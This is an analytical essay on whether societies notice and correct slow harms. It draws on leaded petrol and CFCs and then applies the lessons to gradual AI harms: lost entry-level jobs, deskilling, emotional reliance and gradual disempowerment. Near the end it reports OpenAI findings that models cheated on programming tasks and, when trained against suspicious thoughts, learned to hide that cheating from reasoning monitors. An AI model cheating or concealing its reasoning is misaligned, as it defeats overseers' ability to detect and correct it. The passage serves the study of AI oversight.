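When chlorine monoxide rises by 4 per cent a year, ozone loss speeds up by about 8 per cent a year. With six times the natural amount of chlorine, ozone disappears 36 times as fast. People have less time to respond to a harm that accelerates like this than to a steady one.

The Antarctic ozone hole also gave a clearer alarm than slow thinning over the whole planet would have. According to *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*, a history of cooling gases, the ozone issue had faded from public attention after 1982. The hole revived that attention. It opened over a continent with almost no inhabitants, which the book containing Crutzen's essay lists among the fortunate circumstances, along with the aircraft research and the long British record. Slow global thinning might have done more harm to people before any government acted.

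In the lead case, the 1920s committee and companies passed over ethanol, a known alternative. Because this was a decision, it counts in full against the society that made it, whereas a defender of self-correction could ask for some allowance for bad luck.

Some successes since 1987 owed less to chance. Scientists detected the illegal CFC-11 emissions because they were measuring the air for that purpose. Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020), in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, list unexpected emissions of several other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and HFCs, which scientists found while the treaty was in force. Earlier, UNEP had warned of new ozone-depleting chemicals that the treaty did not cover, as the news site edie reported in *New uncontrolled chemicals threaten ozone layer, says United Nations*.

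This reply is better evidence that societies notice such problems than that they fix them. Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara wrote their article to urge governments to close the gaps they describe, and feedstock leaks continue. The reply also applies only to ozone, since no comparable network monitors lead.

### Harms that are on no list

Both cases are phase-outs, so whoever chose them already knew how they ended. Because the product is eventually removed in every phase-out, we cannot learn from phase-outs alone how often societies fail to remove harmful products.

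A list of all the slow harms that people have noticed would be fairer, but it would still be incomplete. Let d be the share of slow harms that a society notices, and c the share of the noticed ones that it corrects. The share it corrects overall is

d × c

but a list of noticed harms can reveal only c. Suppose there have been 20 slow harms, and that society noticed 8 and corrected 6. A historian working from the 8 would report a success rate of 75 per cent. The true rate would be 30 per cent.

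Nobody knows d, the share of slow harms that get noticed, but ozone loss shows that it was below 1 for a time. If Guan and colleagues are right, the loss was measurable in principle by the late 1950s. Yet a list of slow harms drawn up in 1970 would have left it out. The harms that get noticed are also likely to be easier to trace. A harm with many small causes, each of which also occurs naturally, would be much harder to trace than the damage from CFCs.

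The most extreme selection effect concerns disasters that leave no one to record them. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom work through the arithmetic in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Let P be the probability that a catastrophe happened in some past period, and Q the probability that humanity survives it. People who are alive to look back will find the catastrophe in their past with probability

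PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is one half and Q is one tenth, this comes to 0.05/0.55, or about 9 per cent. Survivors would conclude that the catastrophe was unlikely, although it had an even chance of happening. As Q approaches zero, the past looks safe however dangerous it was.

For harms like these two, Q is close to 1. Leaded petrol injured and killed a great many people without threatening the survival of the species, and humanity would probably have survived even a worldwide ozone hole. The missing cases that matter most here are the harms nobody noticed. The formula matters more for claims about threats to everyone's survival, such as Gilgallon's suggestion that ozone depletion may have been the first global catastrophic risk humanity dealt with. If humanity had failed to deal with an earlier threat to everyone's survival, nobody would be left to make the comparison.

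### A list drawn up by someone else

One way to reduce the selection problem is to use a list made for another purpose. The best-known collection of slow harms is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. The first has 14 case studies, including asbestos, overfishing and the ozone layer. The second adds lead in petrol, mercury, DDT and second-hand tobacco smoke. Farman wrote the chapter on ozone and Needleman co-wrote the one on lead, and each had helped discover the harm he described.

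The editors asked the writers to judge each case by the "spirit of the times" rather than with hindsight, according to edie's report *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. This guards against blaming people for ignoring what they could not have known, but it doesn't make the cases a fair sample. The first volume includes only cases where people had an early warning and took no preventive action. It shows that the delay over lead was not an isolated case, but it cannot show how often societies act late, because it leaves out harms that governments stopped promptly.

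Critics of the first volume asked about the opposite mistake, in which governments act on a warning that turns out to be wrong. The editors had looked for such cases and invited industry representatives to suggest some, but found none they considered suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched more thoroughly in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They collected 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms, most of them from a few authors who argue that governments regulate too much, and checked each against current scientific reviews. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence had shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the risk did not exist.

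Only four of the 88 cases that critics had called false alarms proved to be so. About a third were real risks, such as acid rain, which had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States. In another third, the evidence was still unsettled. The rest included alarms that never led to regulation, such as the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, and cases where the critics had looked at only part of the risk or where removing one danger would have created another.

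The four were an American programme to plant extra maize in 1971 against a crop disease that did not return, a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiating food, and the swine flu vaccination of 1976. In January 1976, a new strain of flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918–19. By March, a government advisory committee favoured vaccinating the whole country. One member suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but officials thought distribution would then take too long. President Ford committed $135 million, and some 40 million people were vaccinated. The epidemic never came, and the programme itself caused some deaths.

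American officials acted on a suspicion about flu within about two months, while the limit on lead came 48 years after Henderson's speech. They feared a sudden epidemic that would kill people by the following winter, and there was no such deadline for lead. Governments probably demand less proof when a harm would be fast, so they are likely to act later on slow harms.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. A critical article on the Cambridge Network website objects that their definition of a false alarm is so strict that hardly anything could meet it, and that "high confidence" is a subjective judgment by the people doing the counting. The objection has some force, because the result depends heavily on the third of cases that are undecided. Four false alarms in 88 cases is about 5 per cent, but if every undecided case turned out to be harmless, the figure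 would be about 33 out of 88, or 38 per cent.

A larger problem is that Hansen and Tickner's figure measures how often people are right when they claim that a regulation was a false alarm. Estimating how often warnings are false requires a list of warnings compiled before the answers were known. An American research project described in the grants database Grantome set out to use such a list, reassessing more than 40 public warnings from 1947 to 1973 with decades of hindsight. That is a better sample, though it too contains only dangers that somebody had noticed.

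### Two successes in two

Suppose one ignores all of this and treats the two phase-outs as a random sample. The question is then what two cases can say about p, the share of slow harms that societies correct. The eighteenth-century French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out an answer known as the rule of succession. If every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally plausible at the start, then after s successes in n cases the best estimate is

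(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Two successes in two give 3/4, or 75 per cent. To see why, note that a society with success rate p has a chance of p² of correcting both harms. Each value of p therefore gets a weight of p², and the weighted average is

∫ p · p² dp / ∫ p² dp = (1/4) / (1/3) = 3/4

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The probability that the true rate is below some value x is x³. Setting x³ to 0.025 and to 0.975 gives the limits of a 95 per cent interval, which runs from 29 to 99 per cent.

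If lead counts as a failure, one of the two cases is a success, and the estimate falls to 2/4. The weight is now p(1 − p), and the interval runs from 9 to 91 per cent.

| How the cases are scored | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Both are successes | 75% | 29–99% |
| CFCs are a success, lead is a failure | 50% | 9–91% |
| Both are failures | 25% | 1–71% |
| Both are successes, but chosen because they succeeded | 50% | 2.5–97.5% |

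Whether the record looks encouraging or neutral therefore depends on how lead is counted. Lead is a success if the test is whether its use ended, but a failure if governments also had to act before a generation of children had absorbed it. Even CFCs could count as a failure, because the ozone hole opened before the Montreal Protocol existed.

The last row of the table describes the two phase-outs best. If someone picks cases because they ended in success, two successes were certain whatever the value of p, so the estimate does not change. This row would understate the evidence for anyone who came across the two cases without knowing the outcome, but few people come across them that way.

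The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, but they share an inventor and some companies. If they count as one case, the estimate is 2/3, with an interval from 16 to 99 per cent. The starting assumption affects the result nearly as much as the evidence does. Someone who initially believed that societies correct about a fifth of slow harms, as firmly as if they had seen two successes in ten cases, would raise that estimate only to 4/12, or 33 per cent. Starting from Laplace's assumption, it would take 13 successes in a row to be 95 per cent sure that the rate was above 80 per cent.

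### Within 20 years or after 50

Speed can be tested in a similar way. Take two rival hypotheses. One is that societies usually catch a slow harm within 20 years, and the other is that they usually catch it only after 50. "Caught" here means that a government has set a binding limit. The probabilities below are invented, but they put the two hypotheses into numbers:

| Time until the first binding limit | If societies are usually quick | If societies are usually slow | Likelihood ratio |
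|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 years | 70% | 10% | 7 |
| 20 to 50 years | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Over 50 years | 10% | 70% | 1/7 |

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Each case multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. A person who starts at even odds and sees one harm caught within 20 years ends up at 7 to 1 in favour of "quick", a probability of 88 per cent.

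The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first warning about CFCs, which gives a ratio of 7. The federal limit on lead came 48 years after Henderson's public warning, which gives a ratio of 1. Together the two cases favour "quick" by 7 to 1. If the count for lead starts instead with the private warning to the Public Health Service in October 1922, lead took 51 years, its ratio is 1/7, and the two cases cancel out. If both counts start when the products first went on sale, CFCs took about 57 years and lead just over 50. The combined ratio is then 1/49, and a person who began at even odds would give "quick" only a 2 per cent chance.

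The sharp boundaries between rows exaggerate the difference between 48 and 51 years, and smoother probabilities would give lead a ratio between 1 and 1/7 on either date. The choice of starting point matters much more. CFCs were rare in the air until about 1950, and counting from then puts them in the middle row, with a ratio of 1. The combined result then depends only on lead, which favours either "slow" or neither hypothesis.

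### Where this leaves the three claims

The CFC phase-out is enough to show that correction is possible, even if luck helped or someone chose the case because it succeeded. The bromine scenario limits this claim a little, because the phase-out dealt with a harm that took decades to develop, and scientists had time to work out the chemistry.

The evidence does not show whether correction is reliable. An interval from 9 to 91 per cent is compatible with a society that corrects nearly everything and with one that corrects almost nothing, so citing lead as proof of general failure is the same mistake as citing ozone as proof of general success. The *Late lessons* volumes support a narrower claim, that societies have often had early warnings and done nothing for years.

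Timeliness is different, because each harm has its own deadline, and the success rate of past cases can't tell us when that deadline falls. The ozone treaty came in time to prevent a worldwide hole but not the Antarctic one, and the limits on lead came too late to protect several generations of children.

Two cases are much better evidence of why something happens than of how often it does. Company papers show how Ethyl came to control the research on lead, and the dates of DuPont's letters show which report changed its mind. Findings like these do not depend on how many other harms there have been, and they identify what to look for in a new case, such as who pays for the studies.

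### What an analogy can carry

People usually cite the phase-outs to make a point about another problem. Petteri Taalas, then head of the World Meteorological Organization, told reporters in 2023 that "ozone action sets a precedent for climate action". The implied argument is that the world dealt with ozone loss, climate change shares some of its features, and so the world can deal with climate change too. This argument is only as good as the reasons for thinking that the shared features produced the success. Piper, who quotes Taalas, points out that governments in the 1980s had an easier problem, because substitutes were within reach and politicians were largely united. The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol 83 to 0.

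Scholars have examined this kind of reasoning most closely in comparisons between nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that apply lessons from nuclear weapons to AI. Critics of the comparison say that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies do most of the development. Hatz accepts these differences but finds that most uses of the analogy do not depend on the two technologies being alike. Writers use the nuclear case to describe rivalry between states, to warn about approaches that failed, and to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once took similar ones seriously.

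One failed case is the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. One work that Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and that rivals would see a similar plan for AI the same way. That lesson is useful even though the plan failed and nuclear technology differs from AI.

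The two phase-outs can supply concepts, lags and the burden of proof, that apply to any slow harm. Kehoe's laboratory is a warning against letting a producer run the only research on its product. Anyone accused of naivety for proposing that a two-thirds vote should bind the governments that voted against it can point to the Montreal Protocol, which has allowed this since 1987.

We cannot get a probability from an analogy. Arguing that a new harm will probably be corrected because ozone loss was treats one case as a success rate, and the table above shows how weak that evidence is. Copying a remedy from one problem to another also requires the two to be much more alike than borrowing a concept does. The trade ban worked on gases that customs officers could identify in a container, but a similar ban would do nothing against a harm that crosses borders without any goods.

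Hatz's sample of 43 works also has a selection effect. She included only works that draw recommendations for AI from the nuclear case, so the sample cannot show how often someone studied nuclear history and found nothing in it to use.

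## Whether gradual AI harms would be noticed and traced

Scientists caught ozone loss and lead poisoning because they had a baseline, an instrument, a way to trace the harm to its source, and researchers whom the producers did not control. These four conditions hold to varying degrees for the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) may be causing now. Most of them hold for entry-level jobs, where economists have already found a worrying pattern but dispute its cause. For the loss of human skills, they hold in a few professions. They hardly hold for the broadest worry, that people are slowly losing influence over their own societies.

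### What a gradual AI harm is

Here, a gradual AI harm is damage that builds up over years from the ordinary use of AI systems that work roughly as their makers intended, with no single event that reveals it. Misuse, such as using AI to write malicious software, is different because someone intends the damage. An accident, or an AI system that pursues a goal nobody wanted, usually harms an identifiable victim at a known time.

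*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) similarly divides AI risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. Systemic risks, such as mass unemployment and a growing dependence on AI for thinking, can arise without any single AI system behaving badly, so lists of AI accidents are little help in finding them. The paper cites the AI Incident Database, which has recorded more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, but nobody files a report when a firm hires nine trainees instead of ten.

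Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes sudden from gradual loss of control over AI. In the gradual case, small disruptions weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. Chin's example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered in less than half an hour. Traders had handed their work to the algorithms involved over a period of years. The definition used here does not require a critical event, because leaded petrol did its damage without one. Chin also compares AI with CFCs, but the comparison is about the carbon emissions of data centres, which are physical and fairly easy to measure.

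The three candidates below get progressively harder to detect:

| | Entry-level jobs | Skill and dependence | Human influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Payroll and survey records from before 2022 | Only where a profession already measured unaided work | Disputed |
| Instrument | Payrolls, surveys, job advertisements | Tests with the AI taken away | None that researchers agree on |
| Trace leading to AI | Weak | Good in experiments, weak outside them | Weak |
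| Independent researchers | Many, but reliant on company data | Some | Few |

### The missing beginners

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million workers at American firms. They followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with a sample of 3.5 to 5 million employees. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much a language model could take over or speed up their tasks.

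ChatGPT came out in November 2022. From then until June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The shortfall is

1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%

so exposed jobs employ 19 per cent fewer young people than they would have if they had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent.

The firms' employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 2 per cent, not by a fifth, and they mostly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing the ones they had. Employment across all ages rose by about 6 per cent. This age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so a fall in its employment hardly affects the total. People who feared mass unemployment from AI would have looked at the total and missed the fall, much as chemists in the 1970s watched for ozone loss 40 km up while the hole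 was opening lower down over Antarctica.

Two details point towards AI as the cause. Older workers in the exposed occupations show no comparable gap. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, according to usage data from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to help them work.

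The economists list reasons for caution. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and when the economists compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. Something other than AI may have hurt graduate jobs, such as schooling lost in the pandemic, or the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is best at the textbook knowledge that degrees certify. The exposed occupations had also boomed in 2020 and were already falling back before ChatGPT's release. About 13 of the 30 points they have lost since their peak are a reversal of that boom.

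### The case for remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that economists have blamed AI too soon. They analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Fortune (2026) reports their finding that entry-level hiring fell by 14 to 29 per cent, depending on the country, while senior hiring rose by 5 to 21 per cent.

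The jobs most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top for both AI exposure and remote work, and electricians and janitors rank near the bottom. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.77. Remote work could plausibly reduce the hiring of beginners even without AI, because managers find it harder to supervise and teach people they rarely see.

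A simplified calculation shows how one cause can pass for the other. Suppose the share of new hires who are juniors changes by

y = aA + rR

where A is a job's exposure to AI and R its exposure to remote work, both measured in standard deviations. Someone who leaves out R and looks only at A will estimate not a but roughly

a + 0.77r

Suppose AI has no effect, and an increase of two standard deviations in remote-work exposure lowers the junior share by 5 points. To an analyst who considers only AI, the same increase in AI exposure would still seem to lower the share by nearly 4 points. Lambert and Schindler estimated a drop of 4 to 5 points when they considered AI alone. When they added remote work, its effect remained and the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to a level they could not distinguish from zero.

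They also found that firms and regions that had advertised more remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors. The timing also helps their case. The Harvard economist David Deming points out in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT was released.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied using their payroll records. Controlling for remote work reduced their gap only from 18 points to 15. They also found a gap among jobs that people can't do from home, including exposed ones such as bank tellers and receptionists. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of juniors among new hires. They suspect the difference comes from the data, since Lambert and Schindler relied on online professional profiles and judged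 who was junior by job rather than by age.

Nobody has shown which data set is the better guide. Putting two closely correlated causes into one calculation also makes both estimates less precise. With a correlation of 0.77, the margin of error on each grows by a factor of

1/√(1 − 0.77²) ≈ 1.6

so a modest effect of AI could easily disappear into the noise. Lambert and Schindler tested a related possibility, that poor measurement of AI exposure was hiding its effect, and concluded that the measure would have to be implausibly bad. They do not claim to have ruled out strong effects of AI on jobs, and their data stop in 2025.

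Remote work and AI may be linked causes of the decline. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a post in Deming's newsletter Forked Lightning, argues that the pandemic broke junior jobs into routine pieces that a machine could take on. If this is right, remote work is one of the steps by which AI replaces beginners, and it makes little sense to divide the decline between them.

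### A summer without a spike

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the US government's monthly household survey to study unemployment instead. They studied graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. Graduates start looking for work in those months, and their unemployment rate is normally nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year, so the economists compared 2026 with previous summers. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without a degree.

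They found no spike and no significant rise relative to either group. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking raised the rate by nearly two points, but there was still no significant increase over earlier summers. They did find some evidence linking unemployment in 2026 to whether a graduate's occupation allowed remote work.

This result is compatible with the 19 per cent gap. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer but took a job in a shop counts as employed, and employers were hiring more young people for jobs with little exposure to AI. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York figure that 42 per cent of recent graduates were underemployed in the second quarter of 2026, meaning they worked in jobs that do not usually need a degree. That share was already around 40 per cent before ChatGPT, so it does not settle the question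 either.

The survey may also be too small to detect a modest change. Suppose it reached 1,000 recent graduates in one summer and 7 per cent were unemployed. The standard error would be

√(0.07 × 0.93 / 1,000) ≈ 0.8 percentage points

and the difference between two such summers would have to exceed about 2.2 points to count as statistically significant. A rise from 6 to 8 per cent would be a third more unemployment, and the survey could miss it.

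### Why good data have not settled it

Economists have far better records of jobs in 2022 than anyone had of blood lead in 1922, but they still cannot trace the cause of changes in hiring. Italian refiners used lead isotopes to follow petrol into people's blood. Economists have no similar marker to show why a firm never advertised a job.

Researchers most need data on which firms use AI, how much and for what. ADP removes firms' names before researchers see its records, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not match hiring to AI use at each firm. They instead compared states, using Anthropic's figures, and found that the decline among exposed young workers was steepest where people used Claude most. But those states may also have more remote work. For this reason, University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI*, a press release on Lambert and Schindler's study, ends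 with a call for detailed data on AI use at work. Even those data would leave some doubt, because firms that adopt AI early also differ from other firms in many ways.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed jobs was 13 points in the payroll records and 2 points in the Census Bureau's large annual survey. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial firms and disagree mainly on education, health and public administration. But *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper based on government employment records, finds that early-career employment in the most exposed parts of the economy fell by 12 per cent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared. It also reports an immediate drop in hiring, which is a little hard to explain by AI because few firms had changed how they worked within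 months of the launch.

According to *The Capability Transfer*, the European Central Bank has concluded that the evidence does not yet allow anyone to attribute the pattern to AI or to remote work specifically. The Stanford economists likewise wrote in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the results, that they could not yet say definitively whether AI was the cause. So people have not traced the harm, but they noticed it quickly. The first version of the Stanford study appeared in August 2025, 33 months after ChatGPT's release, whereas the first warning about CFCs came after 44 years of sales.

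### Doctors without the machine

The clearest evidence that people lose skills when they rely on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals already recorded the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one adenoma, a standard measure of quality, so researchers had a baseline without having to plan one.

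In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible adenomas during colonoscopies. After the introduction, doctors used AI for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before and 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

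An earlier American study had found that each extra percentage point in a doctor's detection rate went with a 3 per cent lower risk that the patient later developed bowel cancer. If that relationship is causal and the six-point drop lasts, the patients' risk would rise by about

1/0.97⁶ − 1 ≈ 20%

Those cancers would appear years later, one patient at a time, and no pathologist could tell that AI had played a part.

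The Polish result is only suggestive. The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and the patients before and after were different people. Critics pointed out that the centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first three months and 1,382 in the next three, so the doctors may have been busier and more tired. The detection rate with AI was 25.3 per cent, also lower than the unaided rate beforehand. A loss of unaided skill would not obviously explain that drop, which supports the critics.

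Experiments can identify the cause more reliably. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Pupils who could use an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than those without one, but 17 per cent worse in the exam that followed, when nobody had AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published a trial for Anthropic in which 52 software engineers, mostly junior, learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67 per cent for those without. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

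These trials test learning over hours or weeks, and a gradual harm would take years. They do show that the equivalent of a blood test would be to take the AI away and see what people can still do. Airlines can do this because pilots regularly practise in simulators. In 2013 the American aviation regulator warned that constant use of the autopilot could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft. Lawyers, accountants and teachers have no such routine test. If they began one in 2030, few people who had never used AI would be left to provide a baseline, which is the problem Patterson had with lead.

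### Leaning on a chatbot

Some people also come to depend on AI for company. In March 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI published a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers assigned each person to use text or one of two kinds of voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with the chatbot reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less contact with other people.

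The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot but not how long people used it, so lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more, rather than becoming lonely because they did. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one was better or worse than going without. People used the chatbot for about five minutes a day on average, and four weeks of such light use is weak evidence about the effects of years of heavy use. The 1926 study of drivers and garage workers had the same weakness.

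Surveys can at least show how many people use AI for emotional support or company. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, surveyed 2,028 people in Britain and reported in December 2025 that about a third had done so in the past year, and 4 per cent did so daily. Its researchers also read posts from an online community of people with AI companions, some of whom described feeling anxious or depressed when the services broke down.

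### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. They argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any AI system plotting against them.

Large institutions serve people partly because people make choices as buyers, voters and readers. Kulveit and colleagues stress another reason, that institutions cannot run without people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. A government that ignores everyone's wishes risks strikes and empty offices.

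Suppose AI becomes able to do people's work more cheaply. Each employer or official who replaces a person with AI makes a sensible decision, and those who refuse fall behind their competitors. As AI does more of the work, institutions need people less and have less reason to respond to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live off oil revenue, which tend to answer less to their citizens than states that depend on taxes.

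The three systems also affect one another. Wealth buys political influence, the state sets the rules of the economy, and culture shapes what people want from the economy and the state. If people lose influence over one system, they can therefore lose it over the others, and according to the paper, this loss could become impossible to reverse.

Much depends on whether people keep influence only while others need their work. Pensioners are a counterexample, since most have stopped working and governments still court them. A defender of the argument could answer that working people run the societies pensioners live in and expect to retire themselves. People who own AI systems could also stay rich and influential without working, but that wouldn't necessarily protect anyone else.

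### Looking for a blood test

Researchers studying lead needed to measure both exposure and effect, and they used blood tests for the first and intelligence tests for the second. For disempowerment, exposure would be how much of society's work and decision-making AI has taken over, and the effect would be how far events still follow what people want.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several measures of exposure, including the share of economic output that comes from AI, counted separately from labour and capital, and the share of major company decisions that AI makes. No statistical office publishes either. The closest existing figure is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers:

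labour share = total pay / total output

Economists have calculated the labour share of income for decades, so it has a good baseline. But the American labour share fell by several percentage points in the 2000s, long before generative AI, and economists still disagree about why. Like the fall in junior hiring, a further fall would have several causes and no tracer to distinguish them.

Culture has a better trace. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues examined more than 15 million abstracts of biomedical papers published between 2010 and 2024. They found that certain words that language models favour, such as "delves", suddenly became much more common after ChatGPT. Let p be the share of abstracts that contain at least one such word, and q the share one would expect from the years before. At least

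p − q

of the abstracts must then have passed through a language model. Their estimate for 2024 was at least 13.5 per cent. The method works because libraries hold the older abstracts, which serve as the baseline. It will wear out as models change their habits and writers learn to delete the telltale words. It also shows only that AI helped with the writing, and a scientist who asks a chatbot to tidy her English has not lost control of her research.

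Researchers have tried to measure ordinary people's influence, at least in politics. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared American policy with opinion polls on 1,779 questions from 1981 to 2002. They found that average citizens' preferences made almost no difference to policy after controlling for those of rich people and organised interest groups. Critics replied that average and rich Americans agree on most questions, which makes their influence hard to separate. A fall in average citizens' influence after AI arrived would be hard to detect if Gilens and Page are right, because that influence was already low, or if their critics are right, because the method cannot measure it well enough.

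The most direct attempt so far to measure disempowerment appeared in January 2026. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, used an AI classifier to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against them. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 such cases. Conversations with moderate or severe problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and users tended to rate them more highly than ordinary ones.

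That last finding suggests that user complaints will not reveal the problem. But the study measured the potential for harm in single conversations and could not follow users to see what happened to them afterward. It also looked at individuals, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with institutions. A government could stop needing its citizens even if all their conversations with chatbots were healthy.

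### Who holds the data

Researchers who study AI products depend on the companies that make them, though no AI company controls the research on its products as Ethyl once controlled the research on lead.

For jobs, the dependence is mild. The payroll records belong to ADP, which also gives money to the Stanford laboratory and may review the paper to keep confidential information out of it. Other researchers cannot obtain the raw records, though they can download monthly results by occupation. ADP does not sell AI models, but Anthropic does, and it supplied the data on how people use AI and used Claude to sort that use into automating and assisting. Government records and household surveys provide a check on both companies' data.

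AI companies hold nearly all the data on emotional reliance and disempowerment. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. OpenAI chose the definition, wrote the classifier and ran the count, and nobody outside the company could repeat it. If OpenAI changes the classifier, the figure may rise or fall even if the users haven't changed.

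Companies sometimes publish results that embarrass them, as Anthropic did with its trial with software engineers. Kehoe never published anything comparable. But a company that publishes voluntarily can also stop, and outsiders would not know about the findings it withheld, just as historians cannot list slow harms that nobody noticed.

Developers can also monitor AI systems directly. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can check it for signs of cheating or deception. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a monitor that read the reasoning caught 95 per cent of a set of attempts to cheat on programming tasks, compared with 60 per cent for one that saw only the model's actions. But when OpenAI trained a model to avoid suspicious thoughts, it learned to cheat without writing down its intentions, so using this kind of monitoring carelessly can make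 it ineffective. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its newest model had become harder to monitor.

Losing this instrument would matter more for disempowerment than for jobs and skills, where each use of AI can be harmless and the damage comes from the combined effect. If AI systems come to choose suppliers, rank job applicants and draft rules, their written reasoning may be the only record of why they decided as they did.

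### The case for optimism

The strongest reason for optimism is that AI use leaves detailed records of a kind nobody had for leaded petrol. When someone uses ChatGPT, OpenAI's computers can log the time, the text and the account. If researchers could link AI companies' billing records to payroll records, they would know which firms had bought AI before they stopped hiring beginners.

AI logs are harder for outsiders to get than measurements of CFCs. CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere, so Lovelock could measure them from a ship without asking any manufacturer. AI logs stay with the company that runs the model unless it shares them or a law requires it to. People can also run freely available models on their own machines, where no company records anything.

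Researchers have also begun measuring AI's effects earlier than they did with either chemical. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) updates its figures on young workers every month on a public website, the Canaries Dashboard. Unlike the ozone readings at Halley, the dashboard was set up to detect this harm. Several teams with different data are publicly debating the cause, which did not happen during most of the delay over leaded fuel.

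Several governments, including those of Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore, run institutes that test AI models, often before release. Most of this testing concerns sudden harms and misuse, such as whether a model can help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. Tests before release cannot reveal damage that appears only after years of ordinary use, just as the Bureau of Mines could not have found a loss of a few IQ points by exposing animals to exhaust for a few months. The British institute's survey on emotional support is closer to what is needed to detect gradual harms, especially if the institute asks the same questions every year.

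Optimists can also point out that the warnings about AI have come early and that people are listening. Henderson's warning about lead also came early but prompted little independent research, while Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs prompted a great deal. On jobs, AI looks more like CFCs, since economists began checking the warnings as soon as they had data.

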